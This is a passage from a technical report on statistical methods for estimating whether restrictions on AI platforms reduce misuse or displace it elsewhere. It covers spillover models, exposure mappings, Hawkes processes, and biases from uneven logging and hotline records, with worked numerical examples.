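| Indirect | $\bar Y(0;\alpha)-\bar Y(0;\alpha')$ | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Total | $\bar Y(0;\alpha)-\bar Y(1;\alpha')$ | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Overall | $\bar Y(\alpha)-\bar Y(\alpha')$ | 100 − 85 = 15 |

The direct effect is the largest because it compares restricted platforms with the ones that displaced users moved to. The displacement ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, and the overall effect is the net reduction per platform. If some countries restricted only one image generator, the overall effect would measure the net result of that restriction, and no one would need to guess which rivals gained users.

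The method fails if users cross borders. Suppose displaced users from the restricting countries add 10 events per platform in an equal number of comparison countries. The comparison average rises from 100 to 110, so the overall effect appears to be 25. The true reduction is 5, because events per platform fall by 15 in the restricting countries and rise by 10 in the comparison countries. Partial interference is therefore most plausible for services that tie accounts to a national identity document or payment method, and implausible for open-weight models that anyone can download anywhere.

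### Exposure mappings

When groups overlap, an analyst can specify links between individual cells instead. An exposure mapping is a rule that reduces the whole pattern of restrictions to a short description of each cell's situation. In *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Aronow and Samii (2013) simulated a school experiment and sorted students into four conditions by whether they received the treatment and whether any of their friends did. For AI, the equivalent of a friend could be a rival platform that shares many users.

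The mapping is correct if any two patterns of restrictions that put a cell in the same condition would produce the same misuse there. This is a strong requirement. If the condition is "at least one linked rival is restricted", misuse in the cell must not depend on which linked rivals are restricted or how many.

Aronow and Samii estimate the average outcome under condition $d$ by weighting each unit according to its probability $\pi_i(d)$ of being in that condition:

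$$\hat\mu(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1(D_i=d)\,Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}$$

$D_i$ is the condition unit $i$ was in, and $\mathbf 1(D_i=d)$ is 1 if that condition is $d$ and 0 otherwise. The weights matter because well-connected units are exposed more often. The simulation used friendship networks from 144 school classes, and having a treated friend added about 0.5 after-school activities per student on average. The weighted estimates had no noticeable bias, but a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed students overestimated the effect by 0.42 because students with many friends were more likely to have a treated friend and also joined more activities. Large AI platforms would cause the same problem if they have more linked rivals and more misuse.

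Aronow and Samii also analysed a real experiment in 56 schools, 28 of which hosted a programme against conflict between students. Among students eligible for the programme, having a participating friend raised the probability of wearing its wristband by about 15 percentage points. Taking part and having a participating friend raised it by about 30 points.

When there are many restrictions, an analyst can use an exposure mapping to compare cells in the same week. Twenty platforms over 100 weeks provide 2,000 observations to sort into a few conditions, although the observations are not independent. If only one image generator restricts access, the mapping sorts the other platforms into exposed and unexposed ones. If the company also chose that restriction itself, there is no lottery from which to calculate the probabilities, so the analysis becomes much like a comparison of near and far platforms.

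Suppose platform C gains 40 events whenever A restricts access, but the mapping omits this link. If A restricts access in half of the weeks, regardless of what the other platforms do, C's average as an "unexposed" platform includes 20 displaced events. The analyst misses this displacement and sets the baseline for measuring spillover too high. Aronow and Samii show that the estimate is then an average over all the patterns the mapping treats as the same, weighted by how likely each was, so it depends on how often A restricted access during the study. According to Celli and colleagues, Sävje showed that such averages can still be estimated in experiments if the mapping's errors are only weakly related, while other researchers question what these averages mean for policy.

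A map with too many links is safer than one with too few, because it keeps affected platforms out of the unexposed group. But extra links dilute the estimated spillover, and if every platform is linked to every other, a single restriction leaves no platform unexposed. The analyst should measure shared users before the restriction, since later data would include people who moved because of it.

### A neural estimator with treated neighbours

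Exposure mappings become harder to use when restrictions change repeatedly and depend on a long history. In *When Treatments Spill Over*, Zhang, Shi and Huang (2026) use an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to summarise the histories of each unit and its neighbours. They use these summaries to estimate the probability of each unit's treatment and of its exposure to treated neighbours, then weight the outcomes based on those probabilities.

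The analyst still has to supply the map of neighbours and the measure of exposure, such as the proportion of neighbours treated. The neural network can improve the correction for confounding, but it can't identify where misuse goes. If image generator A tightened access, the method would compare platforms with different shares of restricted neighbours. Those shares would count A the same as a tiny rival unless the analyst weighted neighbours by size or shared users. If misuse moved to a platform not linked to A, the method would make the same error as any other exposure mapping.

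Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets at each of two sizes, with 20 periods and four treatment decisions per unit. They estimated 13 direct, spillover and total effects and compared their method with an ordinary regression.

| Average result | 5,000 units | 50,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Relative bias, neural weighting | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Relative bias, regression | About 30% | About 30% |
| Mean squared error, neural weighting | 8.3 | 5.4 |
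| Mean squared error, regression | About 8.9 | About 8.9 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, neural weighting | 85.0% | 87.3% |

The coverage figures leave out three effects of the most frequent treatment, which had little comparable data. Coverage for one of these was 45% with 50,000 units. Weighting was less accurate than regression for some effects despite its lower bias. For one spillover effect with a true size of 5.4, the typical error with 5,000 units was about 4.0 for weighting and 0.6 for regression. These main simulations used the share of treated neighbours both to generate the spillover and to measure exposure, so they didn't test how the method performs with a wrong measure.

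Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to COVID-19 policies in 3,108 American counties. Strict business rules were associated with fewer later cases, and school and childcare rules with a smaller reduction. But counties and their neighbours usually had similar policies, so the researchers compared only histories in which both were strict or both were lax. This comparison estimates the combined effect of a county's own policies and its neighbours' policies, and doesn't measure spillover separately. Data on AI providers that all tighten access after the same scandal would have the same limitation.

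This method needs far more than a few dozen platforms. It would better suit thousands of online forums linked by shared members, if moderators restricted AI tools in only some of them.

### Models of how misuse events arise

Some misuse leads to more misuse, as when a viral fake image inspires imitations. Kresin and colleagues model such chains directly. Their simulations use a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events nearby more likely. The rate of events at time $t$ and place $x$ is

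$$\lambda_k(t,x)=\mu_k+K_k\sum_{t_i<t}e^{-\beta_k(t-t_i)-\alpha_k\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the background rate and $K_k$ is the strength of triggering. $\beta_k$ and $\alpha_k$ determine how quickly an event's influence fades with time and distance. After an intervention, the record is a mixture of events from a control process and a treatment process, and nobody observes which process produced which event. An event in a treated cell may belong to the control process because it spread from an untreated one. The fitting procedure alternates between guessing these labels and re-estimating the parameters.

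Kresin and colleagues simulated 100 records on a grid of 100 squares, half of which were treated. The treatment lowered the strength of triggering from 0.80 to 0.20. A naive method that labelled events by location estimated 0.36 for the control process and understated the effect of treatment. The new procedure estimated 0.72 for the control process and came much closer to the true effect, though it estimated 0.13 for the treatment process instead of 0.20. However, the researchers calculated these effects using the true control parameters, assuming they could be estimated from data from before the treatment. When the researchers estimated the parameters only from later data, both methods did poorly.

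In March 2015, an Oklahoma regulator ordered wells in one area to reduce wastewater disposal. The choice of labels reversed the estimated effect of this order. Over 100 days, the naive method estimated that the order had prevented 341 earthquakes, while the new procedure estimated 118 more earthquakes with the order than without it. Kresin and colleagues interpret the new estimate as little or no short-term reduction. Results were similar on other maps of cells, so the choice of boundaries didn't cause the reversal.

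Such a model can estimate the effect of a one-off restriction by simulating misuse on every platform with and without the restriction, if the model stays valid when access changes. But without distances between platforms, an analyst might need a separate triggering strength for each ordered pair, or 400 for 20 platforms.

The Hawkes model in these simulations would also be wrong for displacement. Its events can only trigger more events, so if a restriction only weakens triggering on A, the model predicts that less misuse will spread to B (diffusion of benefits), even if many users are moving there. An analyst would have to let the restriction raise the background rate on B and on every other platform that might gain users. If the model omits this effect for C, displacement to C will look like ordinary growth or imitation.

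### Choosing a method for AI data

Assumptions about spillover can reduce random error, but the bias from a wrong assumption doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the weighting estimator has no bias and a standard error of 60 events, while a comparison of near and far platforms has a standard error of 15 but a bias of 40 because some misuse reached the far group. The typical error, which combines bias and standard error, is 60 for weighting and 43 for the comparison. With four times as many restrictions, the standard errors halve and the typical errors become 30 and 41, so weighting becomes the more accurate method.

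For a single large restriction that weighting can't handle, such as X's block on revealing edits in January 2026, the most practical methods are forecasts and near and far comparisons. An analyst can use both because they depend on different assumptions. Agreement between them would be encouraging but not conclusive, since both could overstate the reduction, as they do in the seven-platform example.

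An analyst choosing far platforms has to weigh how easily they could receive displaced misuse against how closely their misuse trends match the restricted platform's. A text-only chatbot can't receive displaced image misuse, but its misuse may follow a different trend from an image generator's. Another image generator may share the trend, but it is an obvious place for displaced misuse to go. The analyst can repeat the comparison with several far groups and report how much the net effect changes.

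If a provider suspends accounts every week, an analyst could use the weighting estimator to find the platforms where misuse rises after suspensions, then use them as the near group when studying a one-off block. The near group should also include other plausible destinations, because suspensions and blocks may send people to different platforms.

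## What uneven logging of misuse does to the estimate

Forecasts, comparison groups and weighting all start from counts of misuse, and nobody has complete counts of AI misuse. The share of misuse events that companies and hotlines log varies between platforms and over time. As a result, a restriction that displaces half of the misuse it removes can appear to displace almost none of it, or all of it.

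### Who records AI misuse

Two child-protection hotlines publish some of the most detailed figures. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports from companies and the public through its CyberTipline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, searches for abuse images and has them removed. The table compares their records with those from other sources.

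| Record | One event is | Who detects it | Basis for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' threat reports | An operation, often with many accounts and victims | The provider's investigators | The presumed origin of the people behind it |
| Providers' transparency reports | A banned account, a report to a hotline or a piece of content | Classifiers, file matching and users | Often none in the published totals |
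| NCMEC | A report, which may contain many files | Companies (over 99%) and the public | Where the upload seems to come from |
| IWF | A report, web page, image or video | Its analysts, the public and children | Where the web page is hosted |
| Incident databases | A harm, with the articles about it | Mostly journalists | The place named in the press |
| Legally required incident reports | An incident that meets the legal definition | The provider | The jurisdiction of the law |

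Threat reports describe cases and are not meant as counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse".

Transparency reports count actions such as account bans and referrals, not misuse events. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but one person may have held several of them, and the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, while OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is about eight times as large, but the companies have different products, numbers of users and detection methods, so the ratio doesn't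 measure relative misuse. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Most of the reports therefore concern images that already existed, not images made with AI.

Laws also determine what companies record. American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, so a company that searches harder for it reports more. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and a similar report from Anthropic, though Anthropic's covers only some features of Claude's website and app. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths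 or disruption of critical infrastructure, but few phishing emails would qualify.

The choice of record can greatly change the apparent trend. NCMEC received 67,000 reports related to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data for training AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page excludes these and gives a total of more than 400,000, about half of which contain too little information to show how AI was involved. The number of reports rose 22-fold or sixfold, depending on whether Amazon's 2025 reports are counted. At the IWF, the number of AI-generated images and videos rose by only 14% that year, to 8,029 (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

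Some AI misuse is probably counted as other kinds of abuse. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had flagged only about 11,000. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that investigators also find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic images from photographs.

Incident databases depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, groups articles about the same harm into one incident. Journalists are more likely to cover the first deepfake scandal at a school than the fiftieth, so the number of recorded incidents can level off while misuse keeps growing.

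### Open-weight models

Requests to ChatGPT pass through OpenAI's servers, where the company can inspect them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, and the developer receives no data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that developers then can't observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful output to its source. Watermarks help little, because users can run the model without them or remove them by training it further.

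Some use of open-weight models leaves records. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users run them through hosting companies, which can keep logs. A hotline may also find an image that someone made on a home computer. But the hotline usually can't tell which model produced the image, so an analyst doesn't know which cell it belongs to.

Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect signals, including abuse of comparable closed models, which may show what kinds of misuse to expect from open-weight ones. This signal would move in the wrong direction as a measure of displacement. If a restriction moves 40 misuse events from a closed model to an open-weight one, abuse of the closed model falls and abuse of the open-weight model rises. An analyst who used closed-model abuse to estimate open-weight abuse would conclude that both had fallen.

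### Logged misuse as a share of true misuse

A simple model shows how incomplete records affect the estimate. Let $Y_{jt}$ be the true number of misuse events in cell $j$ in week $t$, and let $\ell_{jt}$ be the logging rate, the probability that a misuse event there is recorded. On average, logged misuse is

$$\tilde Y_{jt}=\ell_{jt}\,Y_{jt}$$

If each cell's rate is constant, the logged effect of a policy is $\ell_j\tau_j$, where $\tau_j$ is the true effect. The displacement ratio in the logs is then

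$$\tilde D=\frac{\ell_E}{\ell_R}\,D$$

where $\ell_R$ is the rate in the restricted cell and $\ell_E$ is the rate elsewhere.

In the eight-week example, the stricter policy removed 16.8 events a week from platform A and added 8.4 to platform B. The table shows the estimates that weighting would produce at different logging rates.

| Logging rates | Effect on A | Effect on B | Displacement ratio | Net effect |
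|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misuse logged | −16.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 | −8.4 |
| A 0.9, B 0.3 | −15.12 | +2.52 | 0.17 | −12.6 |
| A 0.9, B 0 | −15.12 | 0 | 0 | −15.12 |
| A 0.6 when normal and 0.9 when strict, B 0.3 | −2.52 | +2.52 | 1 | 0 |
| A 0.5 when normal and 0.9 when strict, B 0.3 | +1.68 | +2.52 | Not meaningful | +4.2 |
| A 0.9 when normal and 0.6 when strict, B 0.3 | −22.68 | +2.52 | 0.11 | −20.16 |

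With constant logging rates of 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B, the logged ratio is a third of the true ratio. This can give the estimated net effect the wrong sign. For example, a restriction that adds two events on B for every one it removes from A has a logged ratio of 0.67, so it seems to reduce misuse when it increases it.

Constant logging rates above zero still preserve the direction of the effect and the percentage change in each cell. Misuse falls by 26% on A and rises by 26% on B, both in the logs and in reality. But total misuse appears to fall by 19% when it actually falls by 9%, because A's misuse makes up too large a share of the logged total.

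False alarms distort percentages even within a cell. If A wrongly logs another 20 harmless events every week, the effect is still −15.12, because the false alarms cancel when the analyst subtracts one policy's estimate from the other's. But the percentage fall shrinks from 26% to 19%, because the baseline now includes the false alarms.

If B logs nothing, as with open-weight models on private computers, all displacement to B looks like prevention. The logs would show 15.12 fewer events and no rise anywhere, whether half of the misuse had moved to B or all of it. When displaced users go to several places, $\ell_E$ is an average weighted by each place's share of the displaced events, not of total misuse. Good logs on the largest platforms therefore help little if most displaced users choose small or private ones.

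Even a single company may have several logging rates. Anthropic runs hash matching on its own services, but for Claude models on other companies' platforms, it coordinates with those companies to monitor violations. A customer who moves between the two still uses the same model but may become harder to detect.

Analysts rarely know the logging rates. Even for the Iraq War, one of the best-documented wars, Mukaigawara and colleagues could link only 112 of 3,159 airstrikes, or 3.5%, to civilian casualties, while satellite images showed that more than 15% of the targets were civilian structures. The researchers considered casualties chronically underreported, but the gap between these percentages doesn't give a logging rate because not every damaged house means a casualty.

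### When a restriction changes the logging rate

The same classifier often both blocks and records misuse. If A's strict filter also raises the logging rate from 0.6 to 0.9, logged misuse on A falls by only 2.52 events a week. At the old rate, the true fall of 16.8 would appear as a fall of 10.08, but the filter also logs an extra 30% of the misuse that remains, which adds back 7.56. Logged misuse on B rises by the same 2.52, so displacement looks complete.

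If the logging rate rises even further, from 0.5 to 0.9, misuse on A appears to increase. The sign reverses whenever the logging rate rises by a larger factor than misuse falls. In the example, the strict filter cuts misuse to 60% of its normal level, so a rise of more than two thirds in the logging rate is enough. Neither the direction of the effect nor the percentage change is then reliable.

Blocked attempts cause a similar problem. NCMEC's figures for 2025 include more than 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material from it, and 7,000 of users who generated or possessed such material. If a provider logs both attempts and successes, a filter that stops every attempt may leave the count unchanged. To measure harm, an analyst should count attempts and successes separately.

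A restriction can also lower the logging rate, because some users may learn to phrase their requests so that neither the filter nor the log catches them. If a stricter restriction cuts A's logging rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the logs exaggerate the fall in misuse, and displacement looks smaller than it is.

The logging rate on B can change even if only A tightens access, because A may tip B off about misuse. Anthropic, for example, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considered this appropriate, after disrupting the operations in its September 2026 report. Suppose 100 misuse events occur on B every week and nobody moves there from A. If B normally logs 30 of them but logs 40 after a tip from A, the 10 extra logged events look like displacement.

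Displaced users may also be harder to detect than B's usual ones. In the example, B has 32.8 misuse events a week under the looser policy and gains 8.4 under the stricter one. If B logs 30% of its usual misuse but only 10% of the misuse by displaced users, logged misuse rises by 0.84 events a week, or 9%, while actual misuse rises by 26%. B's overall logging rate falls even though its detection system has not changed.

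War researchers have found the same problem with mobile phones, which may affect violence but also help journalists find out about it. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, checked which insurgent attacks in a nearly complete military dataset from Afghanistan had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be reported. In the news data, phone coverage seemed to increase violence, but in the military data it had no effect. Weidmann also re-examined a study of Africa and found that the apparent effect of phones was smaller for more severe incidents, which journalists are likely to report with or without phone coverage.

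### Why weighting does not correct the logs

Inverse probability weighting corrects for the way providers choose their restrictions, but it has no information about the events they fail to log. With incomplete logs, the calculation behind the estimator becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(W_t)}{e_t(W_t)}\,\tilde Y_{jt}\right]=\sum_w f(w)\,\ell_{jt}(w)\,Y_{jt}(w)$$

The propensity score $e_t$ cancels as before, but the logging rate $\ell_{jt}(w)$ remains. The estimator is therefore unbiased for the misuse the provider would log under the policy, rather than the misuse that would occur. In the example, the strict low-risk week would have a weight of 3.2 whether A logged all 24 of that week's events or none.

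The usual checks don't reveal the problem either, because unconfoundedness and overlap can both hold and the weights can balance the recorded history perfectly. The sensitivity analysis for hidden causes varies only the propensity scores, not the counts. With a longer record, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value, −2.52 instead of −16.8.

Medical researchers therefore treat confounding and misrecorded outcomes as separate sources of bias. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, construct weights that account for both, but they need validation data to do so. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025), which concerns electronic health records, describes an earlier correction by Shu and Yi for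 outcomes that either occur or don't. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability of recording an outcome that occurred and $p_{10}$ the probability of recording one that didn't. If both are the same with and without treatment, the recorded effect is

$$\tilde\tau=(p_{11}-p_{10})\,\tau$$

and dividing by $p_{11}-p_{10}$ recovers the true one. A filter that logs more misuse when it is strict violates this condition.

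### Drift over time

Detection changes even when access stays the same. The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold, from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) to 11.4 million in the following six months. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from 3% to 11%, which suggests that the company's criteria or their accuracy had changed. Its child safety figures went from 5,005 pieces of content to 15,079 reports, which are different units. Anthropic described only hash matching of known images in the first half of 2025 and later added classifiers that can recognise new ones.

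Changes in the law or in a hotline's procedures can have effects just as large. NCMEC's reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which it attributes to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. Total CyberTipline reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC warned that this fall didn't mean less harm and was partly due to a new way of bundling reports about viral content. In October 2025, the IWF began to classify some legal images as "exploitative", and it assigned more than 72,000 images to this category in just over two months, including some that it had previously assessed as lawful.

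Drift in logging can bias the estimate if restrictions become more frequent at the same time. Suppose platform C has 100 misuse events every week, whatever A does. C logs half of them in the first year and all of them in the second. A is strict in 20% of weeks in the first year and 80% in the second. C's logs average 90 events a week when A is strict and 60 when it is normal, so 30 events a week seem to move to C when A is strict.

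Weighting can remove this error because the date is a confounder here, affecting both the restrictions and the logged counts. If the propensity model includes the year, C's average is 75 under both policies. This works only if C's logging rate would have changed in the same way without A's restrictions, and if A was sometimes strict and sometimes normal in each year.

Even then, the estimate gives more weight to periods with better logging. If displacement was high at first and declined as determined users left, while B's detection improved, the logs missed most of the displacement when it was largest. The estimate still has the right direction if the effect had the same direction throughout. Its percentage change is right only if misuse changed by the same percentage in every period.

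### Disguised locations

When users connect through another country, the logs can show their misuse as displaced even though they haven't moved. Suppose a provider blocks a feature in Britain, where people had misused it 100 times a week. Sixty of these weekly events stop, and the other 40 continue through French servers. The logs show 100 fewer events in Britain and 40 more in France, which gives a displacement ratio of 0.4.

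This is correct if a cell's region means where users appear to connect from, and a regulator may want to know how many users get around a block by appearing to connect from elsewhere. But if region means where the users are, misuse in Britain fell by 60 and none moved to France. The apparent rise in France and the apparent 100% fall in Britain are then both false. The net effect is 60 fewer events under either definition, provided both regions have the same logging rate.

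Reports without a location cause another error. In 2025, 14% of CyberTipline reports had an unknown origin. NCMEC lists 12 companies, including xAI, for which more than half of the reports lacked enough information to determine the jurisdiction. NCMEC then saw significant improvements from xAI in early 2026, around the time X restricted Grok's image editing. If the share of reports with a usable location had doubled, the counts for individual countries would have doubled too, even if the amount of misuse had stayed the same.

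### Double counting

One misuse event can produce several records. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, and its total also includes supplements to earlier reports. Among the files that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48% of images and 28% of videos were unique. If each event produces two reports on average, the logging rate is effectively 2. As long as this rate stays constant, it distorts the estimate no more than any other constant rate would.

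A provider's count of banned accounts may rise after a restriction. A person who loses an account may open four more and lose those too, so the count includes one person five times. If the provider suspends accounts more aggressively, the count could rise while misuse falls.

Counting the same event in two cells can hide displacement completely. Suppose people make 100 fake images a week on A and post 20 of them on B, where moderators log them again. A restriction halves the number of images from A, which removes 10 reposted images from B's count. If people switch to B's own image generator and make 10 images there, B's count doesn't change and displacement appears to be zero. If they make fewer than 10, B's count falls and the analyst wrongly infers a diffusion of benefits.

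Threat reports can overlap in the same way, because two companies may publish separate accounts of one campaign. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic describes tracing campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, partly with help from other companies that had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

### Reporting delay

Late records can make displacement look slower than it is. Suppose that in the eight-week example B logs every event one week late. For a policy that lasts one week, the estimated effect on B is zero, because that week's logs contain the previous week's misuse. For a two-week policy, the estimate is the full +8.4. An analyst might conclude that users take a week to find B, when they moved at once.

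Delay also makes recent counts too low. If A tightened access near the end of the record and many later events have not been logged yet, the restriction will look more successful than it was. Once the counts are complete, a constant delay shifts long-term effects in time but does not change their direction or percentage size. A delay that gets longer after a restriction, perhaps because moderators are overwhelmed, can make misuse appear to fall.

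Published totals are often too coarse to show when an effect began. NCMEC released its first figures for 2025 on March 31, 2026, in *The Work Never Stops*, and OpenAI publishes half-yearly totals. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase might come from people who left Grok after the restrictions in January, but growth in ChatGPT's use or better detection could explain it just as well. Weekly counts would at least show whether the rise began in January.

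### Flawed logs in the propensity model

The propensity model also uses logs of past misuse, so logging errors can distort the weights as well as the outcomes. *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* states that the validity of inverse probability weighting depends on precise measurement of confounders.

Suppose an analyst of the eight-week example has perfect outcome data but relies on logs that misclassify a quarter of the weeks in each risk group. A knows the true risk and acts on it. With a long record of such weeks, the analyst would estimate that A is strict in 62.5% of the weeks logged as high-risk and 37.5% of those logged as low-risk, instead of the true 75% and 25%. The weights are then too similar, and some of the confounding remains.

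| | Effect on A | Effect on B | Displacement ratio | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk records | −16.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 | −8.4 |
| A quarter of weeks in the wrong group | −5.3 | +14.6 | 2.8 | +9.4 |

The restriction now seems to increase total misuse, even though the outcome data include every misuse event. A different method of adjustment would not necessarily help. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) compares weighting with ordinary regression for a single treatment and a confounder with two values. In this case, the size of the bias can differ between the two methods, but both are always biased in the same direction.

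Incomplete logging is harmless if the logs capture a constant share of misuse. If the analyst's logs always contain 30% of the events the provider knows about, the logged counts still rise and fall in the same weeks as the provider's. In a logistic regression on the logarithm of past misuse, a constant rate changes only the intercept, at least when counts are large. Random errors and drift are more harmful because they change which weeks look dangerous.

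The propensity model needs the information the provider acted on, and it doesn't need the true amount of misuse if the provider didn't know it. If A tightens access whenever its own dashboard shows a surge, the dashboard's figures belong in the model, however incomplete they are. Replacing them with a better count from a hotline could make the weights worse. The analyst also needs the figures as they stood on the day of the decision. A count for March that the provider completed in May includes events that nobody at the company knew about when it decided on a restriction in April.

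## Correcting and bounding the estimate when logging is uneven

An analyst who knew the logging rate in every cell could correct each count by dividing it by that cell's rate. In the eight-week example, platform A logs 90% of its misuse and platform B logs 30%, so logged events fall by 15.12 a week on A and rise by 2.52 on B. Dividing these figures by 0.9 and 0.3 gives the true effects, −16.8 and +8.4, and raises the displacement ratio from 0.17 to 0.5. In practice, analysts have to estimate the rates, find outcomes that don't depend on them or settle for a range.

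### Auditing a sample of traffic

A provider can estimate its logging rate by drawing a random sample of all its traffic, including requests that its detectors did not flag, and having one classifier or team of reviewers look for misuse in it. The estimate is the share of this misuse that the provider had already logged. If reviewers find 100 misuse events in B's sample and B had logged 30 of them, the estimated rate is 0.3. With only 100 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.39, so even an analyst who knew A's rate exactly could only narrow the displacement ratio to between 0.38 and 0.71.

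Misuse is rare, so a simple random sample would contain mostly harmless requests. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles a similar problem. Pinterest makes posts with a high risk score more likely to enter its daily sample, and divides each post's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. Violating posts were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as in one drawn by views alone. A language model labels the posts separately from the models that enforce the rules, so a stricter enforcement threshold doesn't change the measurement. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5–6.5% from one week to the next.

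The common classifier also makes mistakes. If a platform handles $V$ requests, of which $Y$ are misuse, a classifier that catches a share $r$ of the misuse and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest will count

$$rY+f(V-Y)=(r-f)\,Y+fV$$

The second term matters most when misuse is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one view in a thousand violates a policy and $f$ is also one in a thousand, about half of the views the classifier flags don't violate it. At Pinterest, these false alarms are typically borderline posts.

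If $V$ stays the same, the false alarms cancel and the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $r-f$. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives the same result for comparisons between samples in drug discovery. If one classifier is equally accurate on both platforms, this factor also cancels from the displacement ratio, which is a good reason to use the same classifier everywhere. But $V$ can change, because legitimate users move too. If B handles a million requests a week and gains 2% more when A tightens access, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds 20 false alarms, more than twice the 8.4 misuse events that moved. The Rogan–Gladen correction fixes this by subtracting $fV$ from the count and dividing by $r-f$. Human reviewers have to check part of the sample on each platform to estimate $r$ and $f$.

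Auditors also need separate samples from strict and normal weeks. If A logs 60% of misuse in normal weeks and 90% in strict ones, logged misuse falls by only 2.52 events. Dividing that by the average logging rate, 0.75, gives 3.4. The analyst has to divide each week's count by that week's logging rate before applying the weights, which gives the correct fall of 16.8.

Small changes in the logging rate are hard to detect. If B logs only 10% of the misuse by users who came from A, their arrival lowers B's overall logging rate from 30% to 26%. Reviewers would need nearly 2,000 misuse events from each kind of week to detect this drop reliably, and an analyst who misses it would estimate the rise in misuse on B at 2.8 events instead of 8.4.

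### Matching overlapping records

When auditors can't sample a platform's traffic, two incomplete lists of the same events may be enough to estimate how many events are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals. If $a$ events are on both lists, $b$ only on the first and $c$ only on the second, the estimated number on neither list is

$$x=\frac{bc}{a}$$

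The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Suppose B has 200 misuse events, of which B logs 60 and a hotline records 50. If the lists are independent, B should log 30% of the hotline's events, just as it logs 30% of all events, so about 15 will be on both lists. That leaves 45 events only in B's log and 35 only in the hotline's records. The formula then gives 45 × 35 / 15 = 105 unseen events, which brings the total to the correct 200. The table shows what happens when the lists are not independent.

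| Relationship between the lists | On both | Only in B's log | Only at the hotline | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 45 | 35 | 200 |
| B forwards some cases to the hotline | 30 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| The hotline skips cases B has handled | 5 | 55 | 45 | 600 |

For AI misuse, forwarding is the more likely problem. Companies send more than 99% of NCMEC's reports, so comparing a company's log with NCMEC's records would largely mean comparing a list with a copy of itself. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used official and church records to estimate unreported deaths. Two of the official sources were highly interdependent, so the researchers combined them into one list before comparing it with the church's. Combining a company's log with NCMEC's reports in the same way would leave no second list to compare.

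Matching errors also bias the estimate. A provider may have the prompt while a hotline has only a cropped copy of the image. If the analyst recognises 10 of the 15 shared events, the estimated total rises from 200 to 300.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the independence assumption with limits on how dependent the lists are. They measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and higher when events on one list are more likely to be on the other. The number of unseen events is the odds ratio times $bc/a$. For the counts in the table's first row, an odds ratio between 1 and 3 gives 105 to 315 unseen events and a total of 200 to 410.

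A third list lets researchers check some of the dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) points out that every such estimate, however many lists it uses, needs an untestable assumption about the cases that no list contains. Two models can fit the records equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. The paper concludes that researchers without a defensible assumption should not publish an estimate. Governments do use such estimates, however. According to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021), the British Home Office used the method to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, as part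 of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act.

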